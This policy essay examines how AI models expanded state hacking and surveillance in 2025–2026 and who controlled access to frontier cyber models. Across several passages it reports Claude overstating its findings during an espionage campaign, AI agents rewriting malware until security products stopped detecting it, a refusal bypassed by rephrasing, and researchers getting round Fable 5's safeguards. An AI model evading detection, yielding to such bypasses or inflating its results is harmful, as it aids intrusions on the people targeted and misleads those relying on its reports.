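The China-linked campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is the best-documented case of a state-sponsored group using AI to carry out most of an operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

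People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as starting an attack or choosing which data to take. In Anthropic's example of one break-in, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Stealing and sorting data, the most automated stage, took the AI two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. The model went through the stolen data, picked out what looked valuable and wrote a summary for the operator.

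During the operation, Claude often overstated what it had found, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery, so people had to check its results. The 80 to 90 percent figure may also be too high because Anthropic could see only what happened on its own service. If the group's staff spent weeks choosing targets or reading the stolen documents elsewhere, the estimate does not include that work.

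Ten months later, Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described operations the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian-speaking group, whose methods and targets matched those of Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It took over the messaging accounts of people it was watching, and its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. When security products detected the group's tools, AI agents rewrote the tools until the products no longer detected them. Irregular's flat evasion scores may therefore be less reassuring than they seem, because a 52 percent success rate is little obstacle to someone who can keep trying in private.

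Another group, made up of Chinese speakers, targeted about fifty organisations. Two of its operators were undergraduates. Part of its automated research produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

In the case closest to domestic politics, one French-speaking activist, with no intelligence service involved, used Claude in spring 2026 to hack European political parties, news outlets and think tanks. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations targeted, took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, some of which showed people's political opinions, and built a search engine that let anyone look up members of the targeted movement by name. A government official with the same tools would have had a salary, legal cover and much more data to start from.

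Anthropic also cautions that people still chose the targets and reviewed the results, and that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious breaches. It adds that the attacks were of familiar kinds, although AI had made them cheaper and faster and had allowed one person to handle dozens of victims at once.

### Reading what a state collects

The September report also covers government surveillance, where AI took over work that had previously needed whole departments. *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Sabin, 2026) describes several cases. In Mali, a single consultant to the national security authorities used Claude to build a system that gathers data from the country's mobile operators and compiles dossiers on individuals. In China, intelligence work on religious affairs that had taken "many teams of analysts" is now done by one office,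 which produces thousands of investigations a month. Other Chinese officials used Claude to rate the political sensitivity of people's social media posts and to suggest whom to place under "control", which could mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring.

Little of this data came from hacking. Mali's came from phone companies and much of China's from social media. But the cases show how AI can help with the last stage of an intrusion, analysing what was stolen, and a government that can sort through stolen messages has more reason to steal them. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Google found Chinese and North Korean state hackers also using AI to analyse stolen information.

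None of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models. For sorting and summarising, ordinary ones were good enough.

Three researchers at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital surveillance, used the same cases to study how governments pursue critics who have fled abroad. *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) identifies four changes, which *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) summarises. First, AI replaces some of the linguists, analysts and engineers that this kind of repression used to require. Second, it can assemble scattered public information into a report on someone's contacts, politics, location and vulnerabilities. Third, officials can build it into a routine, so that a few staff oversee a steady output of reports. In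 one case, a system reviewed 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day. Fourth, the results can help officials follow people, recruit informants or disrupt campaign groups.

The Citizen Lab researchers caution that Anthropic's report does not show that the reconnaissance led to physical attacks, that it covers only what one company could detect over a short period, and that some of its attributions are uncertain. Claude's refusals had mixed results. In one domestic case, the model at first refused to write a surveillance report, but after the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten civilians.

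Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Sabin that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. If he is right, AI mostly expands what governments already do. That seems at odds with Forethought's suggestion that opportunity can create the motive to seize power, but eight months of cases, many of them from authoritarian states, are unlikely to reveal a change of motive in a democracy.

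### An example with operator hours

Suppose a hypothetical government hacking unit has 20 operators who each work 1,800 hours a year, and each target takes 200 hours from the first search for a flaw to the finished summary. The unit has 36,000 hours a year, enough for 180 targets. If AI does 90 percent of the work, each target takes 20 human hours. The same unit can then handle 1,800 targets a year, or two operators can handle the original 180.

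In general, if AI does a share *a* of the work, the number of targets each operator can handle rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). The last few percentage points therefore matter a great deal:

| Share of work done by AI | Human hours per target | Targets for 20 operators | Operators needed for 180 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| 80% | 40 | 900 | 4 |
| 90% | 20 | 1,800 | 2 |
| 95% | 10 | 3,600 | 1 |

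The government can use this gain to watch more people. A unit limited to 180 targets would watch party leaders, senior judges and well-known editors. With 1,800 targets, it could add backbench legislators, local party treasurers, junior judges and reporters' sources. Watching these people would be useful to a leader trying to weaken institutions over several years, because defections and prosecutions begin with them.

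Alternatively, the government can keep the same targets and cut the staff from 20 to two, which makes the operation much easier to keep secret.

It is difficult for a government to hack many people without being discovered. Suppose each target independently has a 1 percent chance of discovering the intrusion. With 180 targets, the chance that nobody discovers it is 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 16 percent. With 1,800, it is practically zero. A government that uses AI to watch everyone should therefore expect to be caught, and would do it only if it thought exposure would not matter. If it fears exposure, it would do better with few operators and few targets.

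The example leaves out the cost of flaws, which a unit has to buy if it cannot find its own. It also leaves out mistakes. If operators spent an extra 20 hours per target checking false findings like those in the 2025 campaign, the human time would double to 40 hours, and the gain would shrink from tenfold to fivefold. Well-defended targets would need more human help than average, and those may be the ones a leader most wants.

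Computing also costs money, but apparently not much. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full-length run of the 32-step simulated attack at about $85 with Opus 4.6 and, among Chinese models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On average, none of these models got more than halfway through. Mythos Preview costs roughly five times as much to run as Opus 4.6, which suggests about $425 per attempt. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, so a completed attack would cost around $1,400, which is cheap for work that would take an expert 20 hours.

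### The case that existing tools are enough

Governments were reading the messages of judges, journalists and opponents before these models existed. A leader who wants to follow twenty people can buy spyware, and even an expensive contract costs little compared with the value of staying in office. On this view, AI makes political hacking cheaper for people who could already afford it, so premise 1 fails.

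In an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), James Lewis divides attackers into leading powers (such as Russia, China, the United States, Britain and Israel), advanced criminals, and everyone else. He thinks the leading powers have probably had abilities like those of Mythos for years, at greater expense. He says America's main opponents employ thousands or even tens of thousands of hackers, who succeed so often that better tools can add little. He argues that Mythos most helps countries and criminals that never had skilled units of their own, because it substitutes machines for labour.

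Much of this is persuasive, but Lewis is asking how much more harm foreign states could do to the United States. A state with thousands of willing hackers gains little from needing fewer of them. An elected leader who wants to spy on the constitutional court may also have thousands of hackers, but they signed up to catch spies and terrorists, and some would refuse or talk. Replacing people with machines, which Lewis treats as a saving, could make the operation possible for that leader. Lewis also argues that fear of escalation limits what major powers do to one another, but that fear does not protect a judge from the judge's own government.

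*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, focuses mostly on scale. It argues that the supply of human operators has always limited hacking and that AI is loosening this limit. It also predicts that computing power will become an advantage in itself. A state with enough of it could search for flaws in a target's exact software whenever it wanted, instead of relying on a stockpile. Automated attackers could also keep probing a well-defended network until they found a way in.

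The objection is weaker for the analysis of stolen data, because governments that use spyware still need trusted people to read what it collects. An operator who breaks into a device may not know whose it is, but an analyst who reads the opposition leader's messages knows whose they are. In the 2025 campaign, Claude was already doing much of the work of sorting stolen data.

The objection therefore succeeds for a small number of important targets, because a leader with a spyware contract and a few loyal analysts can do serious damage and AI would add little. It also partly weakens the argument from reach, since a rich government could in principle hire 180 more operators and reach 1,800 targets without AI. But those operators would be witnesses, and AI could reach as many targets without them. Read strictly, Premise 1 depends more on the loss of witnesses than on the number of targets.

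When a government replaces its analysts with a commercial AI model, it loses many potential witnesses, but the company running the model can still see what the government does with it. The cases in Anthropic's reports are public because Anthropic could see them. A government can remove that witness too by running a model itself. Anthropic banned every account it connected with the surveillance operations, but Mali's government deployed its system locally with other models.

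### Defenders have the same models

AI systems that find software flaws for intruders can also find them for the software's makers. In April 2026 the makers of Firefox fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, more than 20 times their monthly average, according to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*. Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing to give defenders early access to the model, and its launch partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, whose software runs most phones and computers. An update that fixes a flaw protects potential victims of political hacking, such as opposition politicians, even if they never learn that the flaw existed. A government that was secretly relying on the flaw then has to find another way in.

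Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run. They compare the new models to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random data to make it crash. Security experts once worried that fuzzers would help attackers, but fuzzers are now a standard tool for making software safe. Carlini and colleagues also expect a difficult transition. When they wrote, software makers had fixed fewer than 1 percent of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

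IAPS is more pessimistic, because attackers now move much faster than defenders can install updates. The average time between the announcement of a flaw and a working exploit fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. Many organisations take months to install updates. In one survey, only 15 percent of industrial system operators installed them at least monthly. A courthouse or small newspaper with one part-time technician may not be much quicker.

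If many people can find the same flaw, a government that keeps it secret can no longer count on it staying unfixed, because someone else may report it to the maker. IAPS makes this point about zero-days in general, and it should worry any ruler who depends on a small stock of them. A government regains the advantage if it has exclusive access to a much stronger model, because it can then find flaws that the makers' own searches miss. Fixing flaws also doesn't protect information the state can get without hacking, such as the phone records in Mali.

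## Who controls access to the strongest cyber models

Premise 2 is that a few officials control the hacking ability that AI gives a state. Control can mean any of three powers, which often belong to different people. *Ownership* of a model means holding its parameters and the legal right to them. *Access* means being able to run the model on tasks one chooses. *Denial* means being able to stop someone else from running it. Anthropic had all three powers over Claude Mythos Preview when it announced the model in April 2026, while a business that pays to use a model has only access.

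A government can block access to AI models it does not own. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, points out that the Chinese government has a veto over which AI products its citizens can use. In June 2026, an order from the US Department of Commerce led Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models for all customers worldwide. Some of the US government's own hackers also lost access.

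An official who wanted to hack a judge with one of these models would need access to it and the freedom to choose targets. The power to deny others access would not let the official hack anyone, but it could keep the best defensive tools from the people the official might want to hack. During 2026, American officials gained a great deal of power to deny access and some access of their own. No public evidence shows that they were free to use the models against domestic opponents.

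### Project Glasswing and the NSA

Anthropic initially chose who received Mythos Preview, giving it to the defenders in Project Glasswing, a group of companies and institutions it had selected. The White House opposed a wider release, and officials gave a shortage of computing power as one reason, according to Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*. The objection seems to have only delayed the expansion. Anthropic later extended the programme to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, give a figure of about 200 firms for June.

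On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, was already using Mythos. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk weeks earlier after a contract dispute. British intelligence also had access through the AI Security Institute.

In early June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency, helping it use the model and adapt it to specialised tasks. The newspaper's anonymous sources did not know whether the engineers were assisting with live operations, but they expected the targets to be foreign networks, such as those of China or Iran (Tom's Hardware, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report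 claims*, 2026).

This is good evidence of access, but it doesn't show much more than that. If the agency needs outside engineers to adapt the model, Anthropic can withdraw them, and any of them could become a witness whose career doesn't depend on the government. Agencies will need these engineers less as they train their own staff.

According to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, a draft contract between Anthropic and the NSA barred the company's model from processing Americans' data, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, personally approved the arrangement. Such a clause would prohibit using the model to hack an American judge. It would be hard to enforce, because a supplier probably sees little of what happens on a classified network unless the agency shows it.

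According to the same report, intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and other companies, whereas Mythos could run on older ones. The White House approved $9 billion for new chips, but Congress still had to agree to the spending. Congress can therefore limit the computing power an agency has to run a model, even if it cannot see how the agency uses it.

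### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models are skilled enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The tests used to make that decision are classified.

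Developers of covered models may then join a voluntary framework. Those who join give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and they work with the government to choose those partners. The order calls for "appropriate" rules on how officials use the models during that time but sets none. It also bars reading this part as authority for a mandatory licence.

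Another part of the order creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury and set up with the NSA's help, to find software flaws, check them and coordinate repairs. Its declared purpose is defensive, and if it works, attackers would have fewer flaws to exploit. But the NSA also breaks into computers, and it may learn of some flaws before the software's makers have fixed them. The benefit to the public depends on how quickly officials report each flaw to those makers.

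Three days later Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the memorandum requires these systems to operate within the law. The briefing also notes that a voluntary scheme does not cover any major developer that declines to join.

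### The shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. The public version, Fable 5, had safeguards that blocked most hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing members.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter barring all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific reason. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

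The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but other researchers could repeat the test.

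The order then affected the government's own hackers. Two people familiar with the matter told Defense One that some NSA analysts had learned they would lose access to Mythos 5. The agency may have kept earlier versions under separate arrangements. A US official said that the NSA's red teams, which attack the government's networks to find weaknesses, had lost access to Mythos 5 because their permission to use it came through Glasswing.

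The Commerce Department relaxed the order on 26 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that "certain trusted partners" could have Mythos 5 again. More than 100 American institutions got permission, according to a Semafor report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. The department did not say how many partners it had approved or how it had chosen them, GovCon Wire reported.

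On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers instead of the public. OpenAI described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", while Wingrove and Metz describe them as partners the government had approved, which would give officials a larger role. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it had limited the release at the administration's request and did not want such a process to become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a general launch.

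Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and the company restored access to Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. It restored Mythos 5 first to the approved American organisations, and kept negotiating access for its other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively.

Anthropic also published its own commitments to give officials earlier access to important new models, set aside a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research, and show the government its threat intelligence reports before publication. The last commitment does not give officials a veto, but it matters to premise 1 because Anthropic's reports revealed several governments' surveillance programmes. An administration that reads such a report early has time to prepare a response or press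 for changes.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework around the start of August but did not publish it. Large AI companies have read the rules, while developers of open-source models were mostly left out, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September for the text, the names of the participants and the legal basis. Two weeks later, the government handed over 132 pages of records. The AI researcher Gary Marcus said in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

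On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records, totalling 60 pages, that it had found on the White House's framework for reviewing AI before release. It withheld them mostly on national security grounds. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal followed a September agreement with a nonprofit. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index to the records, which include the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and a draft executive order that the government cites as its record on legal authority.

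The other 28 are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access" to a covered model. They are dated from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before the framework was finished and for weeks afterwards. According to the index, the names come from confidential customer lists submitted to the office. Most likely, companies proposed customers and officials decided which to clear. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government may keep the records secret.

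### Who held which power

For the Mythos models, the three powers were divided like this in June 2026:

| | Owned the model | Could run it | Could deny it to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commerce Department | No | For testing | Yes, by export order |
| NSA | No | Yes, though parts of it lost Mythos 5 | Not directly, but its director decides which models the framework covers |
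| Glasswing members | No | Yes, for defence | No |

No single government office controlled all access. The Commerce Department cut off access for NSA staff, and the NSA depended on a company that its parent department was trying to exclude. These conflicts would have made it harder to use the agencies in a plot to hack the opposition.

That division offers less protection than it appears to, because a president can dismiss the commerce secretary, the NSA director, the national cyber director and the chief of staff. If all four worked together on a president's instructions, they could decide which models counted as dangerous, which customers received them and which agencies used them. Premise 2 requires only a few officials, so four is few enough. But the record contains no sign that they could use a model against a rival without obstruction from Anthropic's contract, its engineers or their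 own lawyers.

### Competing readings of 2026

The administration presented the June order as a security measure, and the danger was real. Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and a frequent critic of AI safety warnings, conceded that the cyber risks from Mythos were "more on the real side". The Commerce Department lifted the controls after eighteen days, once Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time.

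But the order was poorly matched to the danger, because it applied only to foreigners and a method for getting round safeguards works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy. One innocent explanation is that officials used the law they already had. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so officials can use them to restrict a product quickly without asking Congress.

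Even that law may not have covered the case. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the export rules fit it poorly. Someone with access to a model has only potential access to answers it has not yet generated, and the Commerce Department's export office has said that potential access does not count as a release. Officials might instead have put the model itself on the list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered it came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

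Several critics therefore see a licensing system that no statute authorizes. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026) argues that the executive order set up compulsory preapproval while calling it voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion from the political left. Anthropic lost its product after releasing it, OpenAI held back a product when asked, and an official "green light" came before the general launch. Leicht and Phillips-Robins, writing for the law and policy site Lawfare, describe a process with unknown standards and contested legal authority.

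The case for calling it licensing rests on restrictions on two companies in one month, both of which ended within weeks. Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. The 28 withheld messages are stronger evidence, because they show that officials kept approving customers into September. Just Security had predicted that courts would immediately block any mandatory permit scheme that had no basis in statute, but a court can do so only if someone sues. A company that wants its product back on sale has good reason to negotiate instead, as Anthropic did.

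The secrecy of the customer list matters more to the argument about democratic institutions than whether the arrangement is called a licence. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic one. The Republicans could then use the newest model to search their own systems for flaws, while the Democrats relied on an older one. There is no evidence that this has happened, but if it did, the Democrats might never find out, because the government keeps the names confidential. The Center also concedes that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

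The James Madison Institute warns that an administration that can hold up a company's product, and the revenue from it, can extract concessions, starting with reasonable ones. For cyber models, the most dangerous concession would be a contract change that the public would not see, such as removing the clause that keeps a model away from Americans' data.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) objects to tight restrictions, whoever imposes them. It argues that limiting access concentrates power in a few companies and agencies and distracts from the slower work of making computers harder to break into. It notes that the administration proposed cutting $700 million in 2027 from the civilian cyber security agency. It adds that countries relying on American models have now seen that Washington can withdraw them at will. A European newspaper that depended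 on such a model for its defences would have lost it on 12 June, through a decision its own government had no part in.

Stimson accepts that temporarily restricting Mythos may have been right, but any restriction requires someone to decide who is exempt.

Anthropic controlled access at first, and some people worry more about the company than about the government. It may have chosen the Glasswing members well, but voters cannot remove its executives, and an organisation it turned down had nowhere to appeal. The arrangement also makes the company a target, because a group planning to seize power would gain a great deal by pressuring or infiltrating the team that controls the list. Government control would in principle provide elections, courts and freedom-of-information law as checks, but freedom-of-information law has so far produced little about the framework.

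Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. Such a process would address the complaint about licensing and part of Stimson's complaint. The power to deny access would still be concentrated, but a company or a rejected customer could challenge a decision in public.

These readings are compatible. Officials may have acted for honest reasons, on doubtful legal authority, and left fewer people in control of the models. Premise 2 concerns only that reduction in who controls them. Whatever officials intended in 2026, their successors will inherit the practice of clearing customers in secret.

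### How long an advantage lasts

Concentrated access is dangerous only while it gives someone an advantage. This *period of advantage* lasts until rivals and defenders outside the government's control have an equally good model (time *L*) or the flaws that the model can find are fixed (time *F*), whichever comes first. Its length is min(*L*, *F*).

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is a better measure of *L* than the time another American company takes to match the leader. Rivals such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were already close behind Mythos, but within two weeks of acting against Anthropic, the US government persuaded OpenAI to limit its next model. It has no such power over open-weight models, because anyone can copy their parameters.

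The AI researcher Nathan Lambert put that lag at six to nine months, an estimate the Stimson Center cited in June 2026. If the lag is counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, open-weight models would match it between early October 2026 and early January 2027. The estimate is for AI in general, and the lag in hacking may differ. Kimi K2.7 repeated the Amazon demonstration, but this reveals little about the lag because every model Anthropic tried could do it.

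*F* varies much more. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that a few weeks' lead may have been enough for the makers of important software, such as Mozilla, to fix the flaws Mythos found. For a well-maintained browser, *F* could therefore be shorter than *L* and end the advantage early. For a court whose technician installs updates twice a year, *F* is longer than *L*, so *L* determines how long the advantage lasts.

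Early access lengthens an agency's lead over open-weight models. If the agency has a model for the 30 days that the executive order allows before other partners receive it, a lead of six to nine months becomes seven to ten. Developers also use models internally before releasing them, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins think some of the most serious future risks may come from this internal use. An agency that shared a developer's internal access for three months would be nine to twelve months ahead.

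### The objection that AI spreads quickly

The Stimson Center interprets Lambert's estimate to mean that an open model with the abilities of Mythos should be widely available within a year. If so, the concentration described in premise 2 is temporary. A government that monopolised Mythos in April would lose its monopoly by the following spring, and laws designed around exclusive access would then address a problem that no longer existed.

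If elections come every *C* months, a lead that begins at a random time and lasts *A* months has an *A*/*C* chance of including one, as long as *A* is smaller than *C*. For a lead of six to nine months, the chance is 13 to 19 percent with elections every four years and 25 to 38 percent with elections every two. A prime minister who can choose the election date could schedule the election during the lead.

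The American midterm elections on 3 November 2026 fell almost seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Open-weight models would have caught up about four weeks before the vote if they lagged by six months, and two months after it if they lagged by nine. This comparison is only about dates, and nothing suggests that anyone used Mythos against a campaign.

A government needs this advantage only while it is breaking in, not until polling day, because it can use what it has taken for years afterwards. Messages stolen in spring can still reveal in autumn which donors are wavering.

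Frequent new models weaken the objection further. Anthropic released three successors to Mythos Preview between June and November, each before open-weight models were expected to match its predecessor. A government that received every new model would keep its lead, even though each model's lead was brief. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a leader who stays *L* months ahead can handle tasks 2^(*L*/4.7) times as long, or about 2.4 times as long with a six-month lead and 3.8 times with a nine-month lead.

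The value of a permanent lead of that size depends on whether newer models keep finding new flaws. If last year's models have already removed most of the flaws from phones and email systems, a newer model may find few more, and the lead would matter little. But the government with the newest model can always break in if each generation finds kinds of flaw that the previous one could not recognise. The evidence from 2026 is mixed: Mythos Preview found decades-old flaws, but fully hardened targets withstood attack in Irregular's tests.

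The objection holds if a government gets exclusive access only once and briefly, well before an election, and attacks software whose makers issue updates quickly. It is weaker if the government keeps getting new models, and weaker still if the victims are slow to install updates. An open-weight model doesn't protect a local newspaper until somebody there runs it and fixes the flaws it finds.

The spread of open-weight models creates a different problem, because no company can watch or restrict what a government does with one on its own machines. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that users can also remove the safeguards built into such a model. Most governments have no leading AI company to pressure and no place on a list of trusted partners. For them, a slightly older model that nobody can switch off may be more useful than Mythos.

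## What makes legal limits on government hacking weak

Where no company can monitor or restrict a government's use of AI, the law has to be the main restraint. Premise 3 is that the law does not reliably stop officials from using hacking tools domestically.

Most countries make hacking a crime and then exempt the state in some circumstances, so the ban itself settles little. Legal constraints are weak if the rules on government hacking are missing, vague, or not enforceable against the officials they bind. Six questions help to identify which of these faults a country has:

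1. Is there a clear, published legal basis for government hacking?
2. Must someone independent approve an operation in advance?
3. Does the law limit who the targets can be and what officials may do with the data?
4. Can an overseer see the operations themselves?
5. Do targets eventually learn of the hacking, and can they get a remedy?
6. Can the state punish officials who break the rules, and are the overseers safe from dismissal?

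A country can do well on most of these and still fail to restrain anyone, because some protections only work together. If an inspector has a 50 percent chance of discovering an unlawful hack, and a prosecutor then has a 50 percent chance of convicting the officer responsible, the officer faces a 25 percent risk of punishment. If a minister appoints a loyal prosecutor who would convict in only 2 percent of cases, the risk falls to 1 percent, even though the inspector is just as likely to discover the hack.

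The first five questions follow the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the 46 members of the Council of Europe. The court also considers whether overseers are independent, but two of its main surveillance cases barely address what happens when a leader dismisses those overseers.

### Ministerial approval in Hungary

Máté Szabó and Beatrix Vissy worked for a Hungarian watchdog organisation that criticised the government. In 2011 Hungary set up an anti-terrorism police unit, known as TEK, with powers to search homes secretly, open letters and read the contents of computers. TEK needed a court's permission to use these powers to investigate particular crimes, but only the justice minister's permission to use them to gather intelligence for national security. The minister's permission lasted 90 days, and the minister could renew it despite having no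 right to know what the surveillance had found.

In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), neither applicant could show that TEK, Hungary's counter-terrorism police, had ever watched them. The European Court of Human Rights heard the case anyway, because a secret surveillance law threatens free communication for everyone it could apply to. The court ruled unanimously that Hungary had violated the right to private life.

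The court accepted that Hungary's power had a basis in published law and that terms such as "terrorist acts" were clear enough, but it found fault with how officials could use the power. A request could describe its targets as "a range of persons", which might include anyone, and TEK did not have to supply facts connecting those people with terrorism. TEK never had to tell its targets about the surveillance, even afterwards. A parliamentary committee received general reports but apparently not the detailed files, and the ombudsman had never looked into secret surveillance. The government could not give the court an example of supervision working in practice.

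The Hungarian government argued that a minister is better placed than a judge to authorise surveillance. The court thought this might be true of running operations, but not of deciding whether an intrusion was strictly necessary. Emergencies did not justify leaving the decision to a minister either, because Hungarian law already let the head of a service approve surveillance for up to 72 hours.

To be "strictly necessary," surveillance had to be necessary both for protecting democratic institutions in general and for obtaining vital intelligence in the particular operation. Just Security reads the second condition as support for requiring both suspicion of the individual and approval by a judge. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque agreed with the result but objected that the other judges had departed from a standard set weeks earlier in a Russian case.

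After the judgment, Hungary still left approval with the justice minister, and in 2022 the court found the same violation again in *Hüttl v. Hungary*.

### Judicial approval in Poland

Polish police already needed a court's permission for most of their secret surveillance when the chair of the Warsaw bar and four people who worked with non-governmental organisations successfully challenged the system. The European Court of Human Rights' *Right to respect for private life* (2024), a summary of the judgment in *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska v. Poland*, explains why court permission was not enough of a safeguard. The law did not require judges to check for reasonable suspicion against the target or any evidence of a crime. It gave too little protection to conversations between lawyers and clients. The police also did not have to tell people about the surveillance, even years later.

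The court found two further violations. Phone and internet companies had to keep records of everyone's communications for 12 months, and the security services could consult them at any time. Under an anti-terrorism law, the head of the internal security agency could order surveillance for three months without independent approval. A minister and the prosecutor general, who was also the minister of justice, supervised the agency.

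Polish courts approved as many as 99 percent of wiretap requests, according to EDRi's *Secret surveillance in Poland violates citizens’ privacy rights*, which argues that the procedure gave them a strong incentive to do so. Such a high rate could mean that police were careful to submit only proper requests, but it still limits how much abuse the judges could have stopped. If 5 percent of requests were abusive and judges refused 1 percent of all requests, they approved at least four-fifths of the abusive ones. If fewer than 1 percent were abusive, judges might have refused them all. Someone would have to read the files to find out how many were abusive, but Polish law provided no adequate review of surveillance that did not lead to prosecution.

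Limits on storing and disclosing data matter even for people who are not targets. The European Court of Human Rights' *Kaczmarek v. Poland* (2024) concerned a woman whose phone conversation was recorded during surveillance of someone else and disclosed at a press conference. The court ruled that neither the disclosure nor the storage had a proper basis in law. A government that can publish what it records can use it for political ends, even if a judge approved the recording.

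The first complaint in *Pietrzak* reached the European Court of Human Rights in September 2017, and the judgment came in May 2024. In between, Poland held two parliamentary elections and a presidential one, and its security services used spyware on a leading figure in the opposition's 2019 campaign. The party that passed the surveillance laws had already lost power in December 2023, after an election. The ruling came too late to protect anyone in those campaigns, and it could not repeal the Polish law. Council of Europe governments supervise compliance, but the new Polish government, which had inherited the same powers, was responsible for rewriting the rules.

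### Britain's double lock

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 meets many of the objections that the court raised in these cases. Its rules on hacking, which it calls "equipment interference", are public. An intelligence agency normally needs a warrant issued by a minister and approved by a judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge. In an emergency the minister can issue the warrant before a commissioner approves it, but a commissioner must review the decision within three working days.

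The commissioners' office also inspects the agencies and publishes annual figures. People who suspect that an agency has hacked them can complain to a special tribunal without proving it first. Removing a commissioner normally requires a vote in both houses of Parliament, so a prime minister cannot simply dismiss one who refuses too many warrants.

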